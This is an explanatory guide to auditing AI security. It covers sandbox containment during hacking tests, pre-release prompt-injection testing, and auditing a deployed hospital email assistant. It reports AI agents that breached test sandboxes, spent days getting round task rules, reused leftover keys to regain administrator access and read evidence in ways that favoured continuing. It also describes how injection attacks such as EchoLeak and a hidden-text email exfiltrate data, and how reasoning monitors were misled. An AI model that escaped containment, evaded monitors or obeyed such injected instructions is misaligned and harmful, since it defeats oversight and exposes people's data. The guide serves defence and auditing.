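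By default, Anthropic wants the sandbox to connect only to the model's API, with the API keys stored outside the sandbox. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes essential because real attackers use the internet. If a tester makes this case, the auditor should ask for a list of permitted destinations and for evidence that the monitoring can stop a run that connects to anything else.

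The prompt should give an instruction such as "You should not access the internet" rather than a claim such as "You do not have internet access", which may be false. Anthropic's models used that claim as a reason to believe that real systems were part of the simulation. Even clear instructions don't replace a technical barrier. ExploitGym told agents to use only one specified weakness in each task, and many spent days trying to get round that rule.

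Testers should also confirm that each task can be solved. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. But a developer that dropped every unsolved task could not measure whether a new model was better than its predecessors. A reasonable compromise is to keep the hard tasks, remove those known to be impossible, and give the agent a way to stop and report that a task seems broken.

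Live monitoring matters because reviewing a sample afterwards is unlikely to catch rare events. Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first reviewed were involved in the three breaches. A reviewer who read a random 1% of the transcripts would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six. Even a reviewer who recognised every breach on sight would have had to read about 39% of the transcripts for a 95% chance of catching at least one.

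The monitor also needs the right information. Ordinary security software flags most of what happens in a hacking test, because the model is supposed to attack things. Software that reads the model's reasoning can be misled by it. When Anthropic tried new monitors of this kind on the old transcripts, they missed the malicious package because they relied on the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Network traffic is a more reliable signal in a sealed test, where any connection to an unapproved address is a breach regardless of the model's reasoning.

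Whoever is on duty must be able to stop a run on suspicion alone. Restarting it should require more evidence, including an explanation of what the agents were doing and proof that staff have cancelled every key the agents could have copied. At OpenAI, agents running a different internal model found signing keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access.

An affected organisation may learn of the attack only from the developer. It needs to know when the attack happened, which accounts and data the model reached, and which traces to look for in its logs. A contract should require testers to notify the developer within hours and specify whether the testers or the developer will contact the victims. The developer shouldn't wait for a complete investigation, because the victim can change its passwords while it continues.

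The software firm that built the hospital's assistant needs a shorter version of the same checklist. If its dummy calendar is connected to a working mail server, a test could send false confirmations to real people. The firm should block outgoing mail and give its invented patients addresses at a domain such as example.com, which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register it.

### Who should verify the isolation?

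In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI both developed the models and ran the environment, so it alone was responsible for the boundary. Responsibility is harder to assign when an outside contractor runs the test, because the developer, the contractor and the test's author could each have checked the boundary. Irregular was both contractor and author, but often one organisation writes a test and others run it.

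The contractor has the most control over the environment. Irregular could inspect and change the network settings, and one check there would have protected several customers. Customers also pay a testing company partly for its expertise in running tests safely. But a contractor with a deadline of two or three days has a reason to skip slow checks, and it may not know how capable an unreleased model is.

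The argument for holding the developer accountable is that it decided to let someone run a dangerous model with reduced safeguards. It knows the model best and can refuse access until it sees proof of isolation. Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", which is sensible for repairs but doesn't settle who should have checked the isolation. A developer can't inspect the contractor's network without the contractor's help.

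A test's author knows which tasks are impossible, which names are invented and whether the test needs the internet. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way. But the author can't inspect the network of everyone who downloads the test, so it is fair to expect the author to publish a warning and a list of requirements, and whoever runs the test to verify that the requirements are met.

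When three parties could each be responsible for a test, each can assume that another has done the job, so every test should have a single named owner. At OpenAI, one team saw the message board in May, on-call staff saw suspicious activity in June, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board. An owner who received all three reports would have had a much better chance of connecting them.

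A named owner can become a scapegoat, or may hesitate to delay an important launch. Both risks are smaller if the owner is accountable for whether the checks took place, not for every unknown flaw. Anyone on duty should be able to stop the run, and the owner should need a second person's approval to restart it.

For commercial testing, the test owner should work for the developer. The contractor would test the isolation, and the owner would withhold the model until the contractor supplied the results. A government institute should appoint its own test owner, because a developer in charge of an independent test could end it when the results looked bad. The developer should still be able to cut off a model that is attacking outsiders, provided it records the reason.

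### What is still disputed or undisclosed

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular explains who had agreed to verify the connection. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents. The Record reported in August that Irregular had not said how many incidents there were in total.

Accounts also differ on how far the models were at fault. In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. In its September assessment, it withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed and found that they had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing. When researchers replayed the malicious-package case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Irregular maintains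 that the name-clash incident reveals nothing notable about any particular model. An auditor needn't settle this before acting, because a working barrier would have prevented the breaches either way.

The motive for the Hugging Face attack matters more in practice. OpenAI's technical report describes agents looking for solutions online, whereas Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. If Wijk and colleagues are right, removing the answers from the internet would not have prevented the attack.

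Their investigation is the main independent evidence about the case, but it has limits. OpenAI set the dates to cover and agreed with the investigators on seven questions to investigate, six of them close to ones METR had already published. The agreement did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They spent six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse the transcripts. Their findings are good evidence of what the agents did, but they can't show whether OpenAI's new containment works.

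METR wants future investigations to examine root causes and whether the planned countermeasures would work. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and gives METR access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the breaches. METR had not yet reported its findings when Anthropic published its September assessment.

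## Testing the model before release

Once a developer can contain a model, it can test how well the model resists attack. This test covers only the model, before the software firm adds its own instructions and tools. Tests of the finished assistant come later.

### Before the first attack

The testers begin with a threat model. For the model behind the hospital's assistant, it might read: "The attacker is an outsider who can send text that the model will read but can't change its instructions. The attacker wants the model to use a tool on their behalf, knows which model is in use, and can try hundreds of times." The number of tries matters because a model that usually resists a single attempt may still fail at least once in 200.

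The developer then fixes the exact version and settings to be tested, since a single setting can change the result. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 models with multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker keeps talking after a refusal. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, 88.3% of these attacks succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off, and 43.5% with it on. The developer also needs to record the safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as the same model with different safeguards, so a test of one may not apply to the other.

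The developer writes down the attacks, the rules for counting a success and the pass mark before seeing any results. Otherwise, a team that finds 2% of attacks succeed can decide afterwards that 3% is acceptable. The counting rules can also determine whether a system passes. In *INFUSE* (2026), a test of prompt injection against AI agents, a language model acting as judge counted 19.6% of attacks as successful, while programmed checks counted 15.4%. With a pass mark of 18%, the result would have been a fail by the first count and a pass by the second. Where possible, the testers should check what the agent did, such as whether it sent the file the attacker wanted, and have a person read the doubtful cases.

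A developer can choose a pass mark by working back from the harm it would accept. Suppose it expects its customers' systems to read a million malicious messages a year and would accept 1,000 successful attacks, most of them harmless because of limits like the hospital's cap on cancellations. The pass mark is then an attack success rate of 0.1%.

Cisco proposes limits based on differences instead. It would hold a model for review if its resistance to the most successful kinds of attack dropped by more than three percentage points, or if the success rates of single-turn and multi-turn attacks were more than 15 points apart. Eight of the 15 models exceeded the second limit. These limits are easy to set in advance, but a model would meet them even if 60% of both single-turn and multi-turn attacks had always succeeded against it.

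### With and without the outer safeguards

Developers often surround a model with filters that inspect what it reads or block what it tries to do. Testers should attack the model with these filters on and again with them off.

In July 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 both with and without safeguards. One test had 129 scenarios in which the model used a web browser, with ten attack attempts at each. Without safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded when the model could reason first, compared with 29.7% for an earlier model, Mythos 5. With the strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded against either model. A customer who saw only the results with safeguards would think the models equally resistant, which would be a serious mistake for a firm planning to use one without them.

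Safeguards don't always help much. In a coding test, Anthropic's filter for incoming material reduced the success rate of attacks on Mythos 5 only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack rose from 8 to 11 out of 40. The rise may well be due to chance, but these figures give little evidence that the filter protected the model.

### What two public competitions found

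Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, runs public competitions in which anyone can attack leading models for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers from Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, reports on one held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants got every model to break its rules in every way the organisers had specified. Attacks hidden in material that the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to it. The higher rate matters for the hospital because its assistant reads strangers' emails all day.

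The organisers turned the best attacks into a standard test. In 2025, most models failed on nearly all the targeted behaviours within 10 to 100 attempts. By July 2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting the test because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Models have become better at resisting those particular attacks.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition limited to instructions hidden in outside material. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

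Successful attacks rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the competition, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 also worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, but none of the sampled attacks that beat one of the weakest models worked on Opus 4.5. A developer that takes its test attacks from weak models is therefore giving its own model an easy test.

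The researchers warn against treating these rates as measures of security in real use. Participants could see the conversation before attacking and knew exactly which action to aim for, which real attackers rarely do. But each attack had to work in a single turn, which made it harder to succeed.

### Letting the testers adapt

Testers can repeat a fixed list of attacks on every version of a model, but real attackers change their approach when something fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against one model trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% in the original test to 96%. On a subset of the scenarios, an automated attacker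 succeeded 69% of the time, and human testers, taken together, succeeded every time.

The study deliberately ignored how much effort the attacks took. A thief who wants one hospital's appointment list may not try that hard, and the researchers accept that filters are still useful against unsophisticated attackers. Most of the defences were also research prototypes. Even so, the result is a strong reason not to treat a low attack success rate on a fixed test as proof of security.

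Attackers that learn succeed less often against newer models. Anthropic used an automated attacker from Gray Swan, which made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. It succeeded in 0.56% of attempts against Opus 5 with reasoning on, down from 7.03% for Opus 4.8. However, the attacker had been refined against earlier models, so it had not fully adapted to Opus 5. Anthropic had previously paid outsiders to attack what was then its latest model directly, but it was still setting up that exercise for Opus 5 when it published these results.

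The developer should therefore run the fixed list first and then give skilled people enough time, the model's responses and a description of the safeguards. They often have too little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biology capabilities, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra before release. According to the standard SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and disclosed this, as any tester in that position should.

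### Repairing and retesting

The developer has to test the model again after any repair. If the developer trained the model on the successful attacks, rerunning them shows only that the model has learned to recognise them, so the testers should hold back some attacks from the start and write new ones after the repair. They should also rerun the ordinary tasks, because a model could pass every injection test by refusing to read any email.

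A repair can also work against one kind of attack but do little against another. OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. The Hacker News' *OpenAI's GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5 on a test of direct prompt injection. But when Anthropic ran both models through a Gray Swan test of hidden instructions, an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol and 20.8% against GPT-5.5. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and designed neither the models nor their safeguards, so an auditor would want someone else to repeat the comparison. The two findings are compatible, though, and the second is more relevant to the hospital.

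### What a low number proves

If testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 1%, but they can't claim that it is zero. If the rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. When no attempt succeeds, dividing three by the number of attempts gives the approximate upper limit at 95% confidence.

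| Successes in the test | Highest true rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 26% |
| 0 of 300 | 1.0% |
| 2 of 300 | 2.1% |
| 0 of 3,000 | 0.1% |

A developer with a pass mark of 0.1% therefore needs about 3,000 attempts with no successes. The attempts also have to be independent. If testers make 300 emails by rewording ten basic attacks, a model that recognises an attack will probably resist all 30 versions of it, so the evidence may be closer to the first row of the table than the second.

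The earlier example, in which 100 malicious emails had a 63% chance of at least one success if each had a 1% chance, assumed independent attempts. In practice, attempts from a fixed collection are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports 2025 attack success rates for that model of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100.

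The likely reason is that attempts almost always fail in some scenarios and succeed easily in others. In the browser test of Opus 5, all the successes came from 11 of the 129 scenarios. About 43% of attempts in those 11 succeeded, so the overall average of 3.7% doesn't describe either those scenarios or the other 118.

The simple formula is therefore too pessimistic for an attacker who works through a fixed list, but not for one who adapts. An adaptive attacker looks for the weak scenarios, abandons what fails and repeats what works. The 1% limit from 300 failed attempts applies only to attacks like those in the test, and the attacker needs just one better attack. Against two of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, the success rate was as low as 1% for a fixed list of attacks and above 95% for adaptive attacks. Extending the list to 3,000 attacks would have made the first figure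 more precise without measuring the risk from adaptive attacks. Nasr and colleagues write that such a test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

### Why rates from different tests don't compare

A single competition can produce different success rates depending on what is counted. The 2025 competition recorded 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, or about 3.4%, but the published average is 12.7% because the organisers defined their rate by user sessions rather than attempts. Other evaluators count the share of scenarios with at least one success, which rises as more attempts are made.

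The setting matters at least as much. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a coding environment. When the same model controlled a computer through its graphical interface, without safeguards, the first attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one succeeded within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time.

Figures for newer models are also hard to compare. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) attributes that score to OpenAI's own tests. The score implies that about 2.9% of hidden instructions worked. Anthropic reports 0.2% for a single attempt against Opus 5 on the Gray Swan test. The attacks, scenarios and scoring may all differ, so these figures don't show that GPT-6 Sol is 14 times as vulnerable. A fair comparison needs the same attacks, number of attempts, settings and judge, and the attacks must not come from work on one of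 the models. Anthropic excludes Gemini 3.1 Pro from direct comparison on the Gray Swan test for that last reason.

Small differences within one test can also mislead. In Anthropic's computer-use test, switching on a filter appeared to raise the attack success rate against Opus 5 with reasoning off from 0.39% to 0.43%, but the increase was only one extra success in 2,800 attempts.

### What a pass supports

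Passing a test shows only that this version, with these settings, resisted these attacks at this rate. A new version needs a new test, even if it seems better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports prompt injection results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every test. But when tested as an agent, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models compared.

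A passing result may no longer hold once a model is given a new tool, even if the model itself hasn't changed. For example, testing a model that could only read documents provides little evidence of how secure it will be once it can send email. Testers can also easily overlook language. If a hospital tests a model with 300 attacks, all in English, it has no evidence of how the model would handle a malicious email in Polish.

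Outside testers may also receive a different version from the one customers get. Mowshowitz points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR tested an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one. Testing the stronger version is cautious when checking for dangerous abilities, but not when checking resistance to attack, because greater ability doesn't guarantee greater resistance.

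Finally, a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the outputs of Mythos 5.2 mentioned possible testing more often than those of other recent Claude models, except its twin, Fable 5.2. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that researchers at the non-profit Transluce found that models gave more cautious answers to users who seemed to work for AI companies, though the effects were small on average. Testers can reduce the problem by hiding their attacks in ordinary work, but they can't be sure that the model doesn't detect the test.

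### Who sets the pass mark, and who can overrule it?

At present, the developer usually both tests the model and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes the practices of leading AI companies, leaves that decision to the developer. Outsiders can repeat the tests, check the method or examine the developer's reasoning.

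The thresholds are often vague. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its higher threshold for biological risk, but complains that nobody knows what result would have reached it. Developers also revise their thresholds, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to two. Revising a threshold is reasonable when knowledge improves, provided the developer does it before the test and not in response to the result.

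Within a company, one executive could set the pass mark and also decide whether to release a model that misses it. That person would have to answer for the whole decision and couldn't blame a colleague for an unrealistic mark. Someone also needs the power to release a model that fails, because the model already in use may be worse. In Anthropic's coding test with reasoning off, attackers succeeded in 17.44% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.41% against Opus 5. If the pass mark had been 0.1%, blocking Opus 5 would have left customers with a far more vulnerable model.

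An executive who both sets the pass mark and approves the release never needs to record a failure. It is easier to set a generous mark, or adjust it afterwards, than to sign a document saying that the company released a model that failed. Customers would then see a pass and have no reason to add their own protections.

Different people should set the pass mark and decide whether to release the model. The head of security would set the mark before testing, and the executive could challenge it only before testing begins. If the model failed, the executive could still release it, but the record would show the failure, name the executive, and give the reason, the extra protections and a date by which the exception ends. For an open-weight model, which nobody can recall after release, a second senior person should have to agree to the exception. In a firm too small to divide these roles, the owner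 can send the dated pass marks to a customer before testing begins.

### What the software firm should receive

The software firm's contract with the developer should require a handover report. The following invented example shows what one could contain.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Version and settings | Version 3.2 of 4 May, reasoning on, standard incoming filter included in the API |
| Threat model | Outsiders who can send text to the model, up to 200 tries each |
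| Fixed tests | 3,000 independent attacks in English: 2 successes without the filter, none with it |
| Adaptive tests | Five outside testers, ten days, 30 scenarios: 4 broken without the filter, 1 with it |
| Pass marks | Fixed: below 0.1% at 95% confidence with the filter (passed). Adaptive: no scenario broken with the filter (failed) |
| Release decision | Released by the head of products on 20 May because version 3.1 did worse; exception ends on 20 August |
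| Unresolved threats | The model sometimes obeys instructions in long chains of forwarded emails |
| Not tested | Other languages, attachments, tools that make payments |
| Conditions | Lapses after 12 months, or if the weights, built-in instructions or filter change |

The failure and the gaps in testing are the most useful parts for the firm. Patients often forward long email chains, so the firm could have its product pass only the newest message to the model. It would also have to test attachments and other languages itself, or block them until someone has tested them. The firm should also ask for the successful attacks, under an agreement to keep them secret, so it can try them on the finished assistant.

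## Auditing the deployed system and its operation

The software firm now has a handover report on the model, but the report can't cover the instructions, filter and tools that the firm adds, or the mailbox, calendar and accounts that the hospital and its contractor connect. If the assistant also looks up the hospital's booking rules or remembers earlier emails, an attacker has more places to leave text for it to read.

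A well-tested model can still be part of an insecure system. Suppose the model obeys one in a thousand malicious emails. That hardly matters if the assistant can cancel only the sender's own appointment, but a single success is a data breach if the assistant can search every patient's messages and send what it finds to anyone.

The deployer needs an *acceptance audit* before real use to decide whether the whole system is secure enough. Later audits check whether that decision still holds.

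### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's internal data. Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails and files they can open. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack from public reports, but they did not reproduce it themselves.

An attacker emails an employee, who later asks Copilot an ordinary question about work. Copilot retrieves the attacker's email along with internal documents. The email contains instructions for Copilot to take the most sensitive details it can access, add them to a web address and present that address as an image. The program that displays the answer then tries to load the image, which sends the details to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

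The attack got past three Microsoft defences. A filter looked for injected instructions, but the email read like a normal request to a colleague. Another filter removed links from Copilot's answers but missed a format that puts the address at the end of the text. Finally, the display program loaded images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any other address on request.

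Microsoft built the product and ran it, so prevention was mostly its job. Before release, auditors could have listed the approved addresses and checked what each one could reach. The same check would have revealed the package server in OpenAI's sandbox.

A customer would have had a harder time finding the flaw in an acceptance audit. The first filter would probably have blocked simple test emails, and the auditor might have concluded that the defences worked. A map of the system would have been more useful, because it would have shown strangers' emails and confidential files going into the same prompt. The customer could then have given Copilot to fewer employees or restricted which files employees could open. It may not have been able to exclude outside email, because options for doing so were reportedly part of Microsoft's later fixes (Reddy and Gujral).

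Customers would also have struggled to detect the attack, because it would have looked to them like a broken image. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a related 2025 flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool. A crafted email could make the tool search a connected Gmail inbox and send what it found to an attacker's website. The request came from the service itself, so a company monitoring only its own computers might not have seen it. The service's operator therefore has to monitor outgoing requests, and the deployer's auditor should ask for proof of this monitoring, such as the result of a staged leak.

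Microsoft was also responsible for containment. It finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the discovery. Customers didn't have to do anything, and they learned of the flaw in June. Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used it against a customer.

### The acceptance audit

The hospital's auditor first records exactly what is about to go live, including the model version, the firm's instructions, the filters, the tools and the permissions. The auditor then maps everything the assistant reads and can do. ETSI requires both developers and operators to keep an inventory of their assets and the connections between them, which is a good starting point for this map.

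| What the assistant reads | Who can put text there |
|---|---|
| New emails and attachments | Anyone |
| Older emails in the mailbox | Anyone who has ever written to it |
| Calendar entries | Staff, and patients whose "reason for visit" the assistant copies in |
| Its memory of earlier emails | Anyone whose email it has summarised |
| The hospital's booking rules | The appointments office |

The calendar is the easiest source to misjudge because staff think of it as their own. If the assistant copies a patient's words into an entry, it may read them a week later as if a colleague had written them. A filter that checks only incoming email would not check the calendar entry.

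The auditor then lists the actions that could do harm, in this case searching the mailbox, changing the calendar and sending email. Four of the five sources can contain text from strangers, so up to 4 × 3 = 12 paths lead from untrusted text to one of these actions. For each path, the hospital decides whether to remove it, restrict it or require a person to approve the action.

The firm can restrict most of the paths more tightly than its default settings do. It can limit the search tool to earlier messages from the same sender, provided the mail server checks that the address is genuine. Confirmations can use a fixed template with spaces for the date, time and clinic, and go only to the address in the patient's record. Even an attacker who fully controls the model then has no field for another patient's message. If nobody needs the assistant to read images, the firm should turn that off.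 ETSI requires developers to manage the risk of functions that a system has but doesn't use, and gives the example of a model that can handle several kinds of input when the product needs only one.

A human reviewer can be an unreliable safeguard. A receptionist who approves 300 drafts a day may stop reading them within a few days. Where human oversight is one of the controls, ETSI requires technical measures to make it work and requires someone to verify those measures. The auditor can mix ten harmful drafts into a week's work and count how many the receptionist stops. If she stops only four, the screen should probably highlight unusual drafts, or the hospital should send her fewer drafts.

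Prompt injection is worth testing only after these cuts, because each cut changes which attacks can succeed. The testers need a copy of the assistant with the live instructions, filters and permissions, connected to a dummy calendar and a mailbox of messages from invented patients. The auditor first compares the test account's settings with the live account's, because narrower permissions in the test could make the assistant look safer than it is. The testers begin with the attacks that succeeded in the developer's tests, then write new ones for this configuration, such as an instruction hidden in a patient's stated reason for a visit.

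One invented patient's record should contain a unique phrase, such as "Heron Lane 4471". The testers search for it in outgoing email, web requests, calendar entries and any logs that outsiders can read. They also open the confirmations in ordinary mail programs and record what those programs try to load, because EchoLeak showed that reading the assistant's answers is not enough.

The auditor also uses the tests to check the logs. The auditor gives the logs to someone who took no part in the testing and asks them to work out which email started one of the attacks, what text the model received, which tools it called, and which version was running. If that person can't do this for a staged attack at a known time, the hospital is unlikely to be able to investigate a real one.

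Finally, the contractor rehearses switching the assistant off. This involves stopping the program, revoking its keys, making sure that no queued cancellations go through, handing the mailbox to the receptionists and restoring the calendar from a clean copy. ETSI requires operators to have tested plans for incidents and recovery, and recommends that they be able to return to a known good state. Speed matters because an assistant that makes one change every two seconds can make 300 in the ten minutes it takes to find the right engineer.

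The audit ends with a decision to go live, go live with limits, or wait. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests that auditors check the records of each new AI feature for a security review, the business owner's signature and a monitoring setup, and ask for the rollback plan. If the hospital goes live with a known weakness, the head of appointments should personally sign for it, since that department wants the assistant.

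### Following one malicious email

Suppose the assistant has been live for a month when someone emails asking to move an appointment. The email contains two more instructions below the signature, in white text on a white background: find the latest message containing the word "results" and include it in the reply, then cancel all of Monday's appointments. The table shows what happens to the email at each control.

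| Control | If it works | If it fails | Whose audit should have tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter for incoming email | Removes the hidden text | The model reads the instructions | Software firm |
| Model's resistance to injection | Ignores them | The assistant starts a search | Model developer |
| Limit on the search tool | Finds only the sender's own messages | Finds another patient's results | Software firm |
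| Mailbox permissions | Cover one mailbox | The search reaches the clinicians' mail | Hospital, from the contractor's settings |
| Confirmation template | Has no room for the results | The results go to the attacker | Software firm |
| Cap on cancellations | One appointment lost | Monday's calendar is empty | Hospital |
| Logs and alarm | Security staff investigate within minutes | Patients turn up on Monday to find no appointment | Hospital, with the contractor |
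| Emergency switch | The attack stops | More emails do more damage | Hospital, from the contractor's drills |

This follows the earlier division of duties, in which each party tests what it controls. The hospital's acceptance audit then tests the controls together, because they can undermine one another. For example, the hospital may have replaced the firm's thoroughly tested fixed template with free text because patients found the template cold. The results then go to the attacker even though the firm's test of the template was accurate. The hospital should be accountable for that unless the firm offered free text as a setting without warning of the danger.

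The cap also has a weakness that a single test email would not reveal. If an attacker sends 1,000 emails overnight and 2% of them get through the filter and the model, the hospital loses 20 appointments, even though the cap worked every time. So the hospital also needs a daily limit that pauses the assistant and a test that sends emails in bulk.

A failed control doesn't prove that anyone neglected their duty. If the firm reported that its filter misses one malicious email in 20, the hospital could plan for those misses. Neglect is more likely if the filter was switched off and no audit detected this. The hospital's investigator should therefore compare each failure with what the responsible party had tested and disclosed.

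### Auditing in operation

Once the assistant is live, the contractor and the hospital's security staff monitor it, and an auditor checks whether their monitoring works. The auditor should not be the person who reads the logs every day.

A staged breach is as useful here as at the model developer. With one senior manager's permission, the auditor could use the assistant's mailbox key from an unfamiliar computer on a Saturday night and see how long staff take to respond. The auditor can also check how staff handled past alerts. If they closed 400 last quarter, most within five seconds, they probably weren't reading most of them.

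Before relying on any earlier test, the auditor has to confirm that the system now running is the one the testers examined. Checking the model version is not enough, because the firm's instructions, filters and tools can change while the version number stays the same. ETSI recommends that developers keep a log of changes to built-in instructions and other settings. The auditor can pick a few changes from that log and ask for the test that followed each one.

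When sampling the assistant's logs, it is better to start from the calendar, because reading the log can't reveal actions that are missing from it. The auditor picks 60 cancellations at random from the calendar and looks for each in the log. If all 60 are there, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the log contains at least 95% of cancellations.

But random sampling is likely to miss a rare attack, for the same reason as in Anthropic's transcripts. The auditor should instead look for traces an attack would leave, such as searches that returned another person's messages or a run of cancellations at night.

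After each change, the firm repeats a stored set of attacks, which needs new variants as well as old emails. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that a researcher found in Copilot in February 2024. A malicious email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link, which the user then had to click. Microsoft fixed this in July 2024. Six months later, Aim Security found EchoLeak, which also carried stolen data out in a web address but needed no click. A test that only repeated the 2024 email could have passed while Copilot was still vulnerable to EchoLeak. Storing each attack with its aim, such as "data leaves in a web address", helps testers try other ways to achieve it.

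Permissions tend to accumulate, because people add them to solve a problem and rarely remove them. At each review, the auditor compares the current list with the map from the acceptance audit and checks which permissions the assistant has used in the past three months. The hospital should remove the unused ones unless someone can explain what they are for. ETSI requires the threats to be reviewed again whenever anyone adds or changes a configuration option, so a new permission without a matching risk assessment is a finding in itself.

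Organisations also need a plan for handling security notices from suppliers. The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors request records of these notices and of how the customer responded. Many organisations set response deadlines using a common severity scale from 0 to 10, but the same flaw can receive different scores. Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. A hospital that requires a response within a day only for scores of 9 or more would have had a different deadline depending on which score it used. Deadlines should also depend on what the affected system can access, and flaws in an assistant that reads patients' mail should be among the most urgent.

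### The stolen keys of the Drift chat agent

In August 2025, a thief used Drift, a chat agent that companies put on their websites, to steal data from hundreds of those companies without having to fool a model. Drift's maker, Salesloft, held *access tokens* for its customers, keys that let one program into another without a password. Many of these tokens gave access to the customers' accounts at Salesforce, where companies keep records about their own clients.

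Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises the findings of Mandiant, the security firm that investigated. Between March and June 2025, the intruder had access to the account where Salesloft stored its code, downloaded some of the code and added a guest user. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) date the thefts from customers to between 8 and 18 August and say they believe the thief mainly wanted passwords and keys to other systems. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 700 possibly affected organisations.

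| Step | Who could have taken it | Audit that would have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the tokens safe | Salesloft | Salesloft's audit in operation, covering its code accounts and token storage |
| Refuse a stolen token | Each customer | The customer's acceptance audit, by trying the token from an unapproved address |
| Notice the theft | Each customer | The customer's audit in operation, by staging a large export |
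| Cancel the tokens | Salesloft and Salesforce for everyone, each customer for itself | Incident drills at all of them |

Salesloft had the best opportunity to prevent the theft. Mandiant dates the first intrusion to 22 March, more than four months before the thief used the tokens. During those months, an auditor who compared the accounts on the code store with a staff list would have had a good chance of finding the guest user. An audit in February would have found nothing, which is a reason to also monitor new accounts.

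Customers had checked Salesloft mainly through paperwork. CyberScoop quotes the security chief of Zscaler, one of the affected companies, as saying that Salesloft had passed Zscaler's security questionnaire and probably hundreds of others. A questionnaire records what a supplier believes or wants its customers to believe. It would have been more useful to ask how Salesloft stored the tokens and who had tested that storage.

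A customer could still block a stolen token by accepting connections only from approved network addresses. *The Salesloft incident*, by the login security company Okta, reports that the thief's attempts to use a token against Okta's Salesforce account failed because of this restriction. Salesloft published the addresses that genuine Drift traffic should come from, and a second list of addresses the thief had used. Both addresses used to break into the web security company Cloudflare are on the second list, so the same restriction would probably have blocked those logins. It isn't a complete defence, because the thief had been inside Drift's own cloud environment and might have been able to connect from there.

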